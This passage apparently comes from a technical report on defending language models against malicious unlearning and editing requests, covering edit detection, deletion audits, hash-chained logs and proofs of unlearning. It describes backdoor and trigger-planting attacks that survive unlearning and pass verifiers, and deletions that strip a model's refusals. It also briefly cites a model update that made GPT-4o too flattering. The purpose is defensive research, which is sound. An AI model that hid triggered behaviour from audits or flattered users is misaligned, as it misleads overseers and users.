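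The provider also needs a saved copy of the old model so that it can undo the release. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model too flattering. Rolling back a batch of deletions also brings back everything that the honest requesters asked to remove. The provider could block that material in the model's answers until it has repeated the honest deletions without the malicious one.

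### Finding and undoing edits

The traces a false correction leaves depend on the editing method. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether a classifier could tell edited facts from those a model learned in its original training. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, then gave the classifier the model's internal activity at the end of a question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next words. ROME left the clearest traces because it made the models give the edited facts unusually high probabilities, while MALMEN changed the probabilities much less.

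The classifier must be trained on examples of edited facts. An investigator who does not know what an attacker changed can make these examples by editing another version of the same base model, and the researchers found that this worked. They did not test edits made by fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues found to have a deeper effect, and both models they tested are very small by current standards.

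A provider that investigates its own model has a much easier job, because it can compare the current weights with a saved copy. A ROME edit adds one simple matrix to one layer, and the provider can subtract that matrix again. This works perfectly for the latest edit but can break later ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first edit changed the value for the key $(1,0)$ by $(-1,1)$. Suppose the provider then makes a second edit, which gives the key $(0.8,0.6)$ the value $(1,0)$. If it now subtracts the first edit, the second key gives

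$$(1,0) - 0.8\,(-1,1) = (1.8,\,-0.8)$$

because the second edit had compensated for the spillover from the first. A safer procedure is to return to the original weights and make all the edits again except the false one. The provider then has to keep the original weights and a list of accepted edits. Corrections in a separate memory don't have this problem.

### Evidence that the data is gone

People who ask for a deletion also have an interest in an audit, because they usually can't see whether anything happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a measure that the provider can calculate from the model before unlearning, $\pi_0$, and the model afterwards, $\pi_\theta$. For an answer $y$ with $T$ words, it is

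$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

If every word of an answer became 100 times less likely, $G$ would be about 4.6. The provider has good evidence of a deletion if $G$ is large for the deleted data and near zero for the rest.

The researchers tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, and none provided this evidence while also removing the data, preserving other knowledge and hiding from outsiders what had been deleted. Their remedy starts with further training that widens the gap. The original model then drafts each answer, and the unlearned model only checks it. If $G$ is too large, the provider rejects the draft, and the original model generates another without the words that caused the rejection.

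This raised the average score for preserved knowledge from 0.631 to 0.955 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 10% of TOFU. It lowered that score from 0.569 to 0.380 on a set of news articles, where the deleted and retained texts overlapped more.

However, the model that writes the answers still contains the deleted data, so the result is closer to an output block than to a deletion. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might be able to extract the data. The measure also can't distinguish a harmful deletion from an honest one. If an attacker got a provider to make its model unlearn refusals, $G$ would be large for refusals, and the change would pass the audit. The sampling procedure might then reject the original model's refusals as well, although nobody has tested this.

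A model can pass other checks while still containing the data. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, trained two models with about 1.5 billion weights each to produce a secret text in response to a trigger, and planted a second secret in the ordinary way. They then ran two unlearning methods on each model until a typical verifier reported that both secrets were gone. The models now reproduced the ordinary secret in only 2% to 12% of attempts, but the trigger still produced the other secret in 81% of attempts in one of the four cases and 100% in the other three.

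The verifier failed because it tested for the secret only in its normal context. The unlearning methods even helped preserve the hidden route to the secret, since the documents containing the trigger were still in the retain set. The attacker has to control the training run, so an ordinary requester could not carry out this attack. None of the audits Che and colleagues tried caught every leak they had planted.

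Such failures can also happen without dishonesty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that ordinary unlearning methods suppress an answer while the model's internal activity still contains the knowledge. A provider should therefore also test whether brief further training or a change to the model's internal activity brings the data back.

### Signed logs and proofs of unlearning

A provider can make its account of a deletion harder to falsify by keeping a log. Each entry $e_t$ might record when a request arrived, which checks it passed, what update followed and who approved the release. The provider links the entries with a hash function $H$:

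$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. A digital signature on each entry identifies who made that entry. The provider could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, review methods that try to prove the unlearning itself. In one of them, the provider saves the weights $w_t$ and the data $d_t$ for every step of retraining. An auditor repeats each step $g_t$ and checks that

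$$\|w_t - g_t(w_{t-1}, d_t)\| \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_t \cap D_f = \varnothing$$

The first condition means that training on the recorded data produces the recorded weights, within a small tolerance. The second means that no step used the deleted data. A dishonest provider can sometimes satisfy both without retraining, by replacing deleted examples in the log with others that would have produced nearly the same update.

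Protected hardware can prevent this kind of forgery by recording the training as it happens. Cryptographic proofs can also let an auditor verify that a computation followed the agreed procedure without repeating it. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for linear models and neural networks, but Xue and colleagues consider the computation required a serious obstacle for both approaches. The proofs are probably furthest from practical use for large language models.

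Even a perfect proof of exact unlearning can't establish why someone sent the request. If an attacker withdraws the examples that were hiding a backdoor, the provider completes the attack by deleting them, and the proof is still valid. Logs are more helpful because an investigator can look for patterns across many requests. For example, several accounts might have contributed similar data in the same week and withdrawn it on the same day. That would justify a closer look, although a group of friends leaving a service could produce the same pattern.

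### Keeping records of deleted data

Almost every defence that acts after a request depends on the provider keeping some information. A limit for each person requires a record of who has already made requests, rollback requires the old weights, and investigating a deletion's effects requires the forget set. If the provider keeps all of this indefinitely, it hasn't really deleted the data. A list of people who asked to be forgotten would also be valuable to anyone looking for secrets.

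Article 17 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, and the regulation also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. These provisions probably cover a short record of a request and how the provider handled it. It would be much harder to justify keeping a complete copy of someone's deleted conversations for years in case they turned out to be an attacker.

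The log can contain a hash of the forget set instead of the data, but an ordinary hash may not hide much. There are at most a billion UK mobile numbers, so someone with the hash of one could find the number in seconds by trying them all on a modern graphics processor. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a long random key that the provider stores separately. Once the provider destroys the key, nobody can test guesses, and the log's chain of hashes remains intact.

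A provider might encrypt old weights and forget sets, limit access to a few investigators, and destroy the keys after 30 days, the same period that OpenAI and Anthropic allow for removing deleted chats from their systems. That would be long enough to notice a drop in accuracy or a rise in harmful answers, but not to catch a backdoor that an attacker activates but does not use for six months. By then the provider could still find the request in its log and take the model out of service, but it could no longer examine the deleted examples or compare the model with its predecessor.
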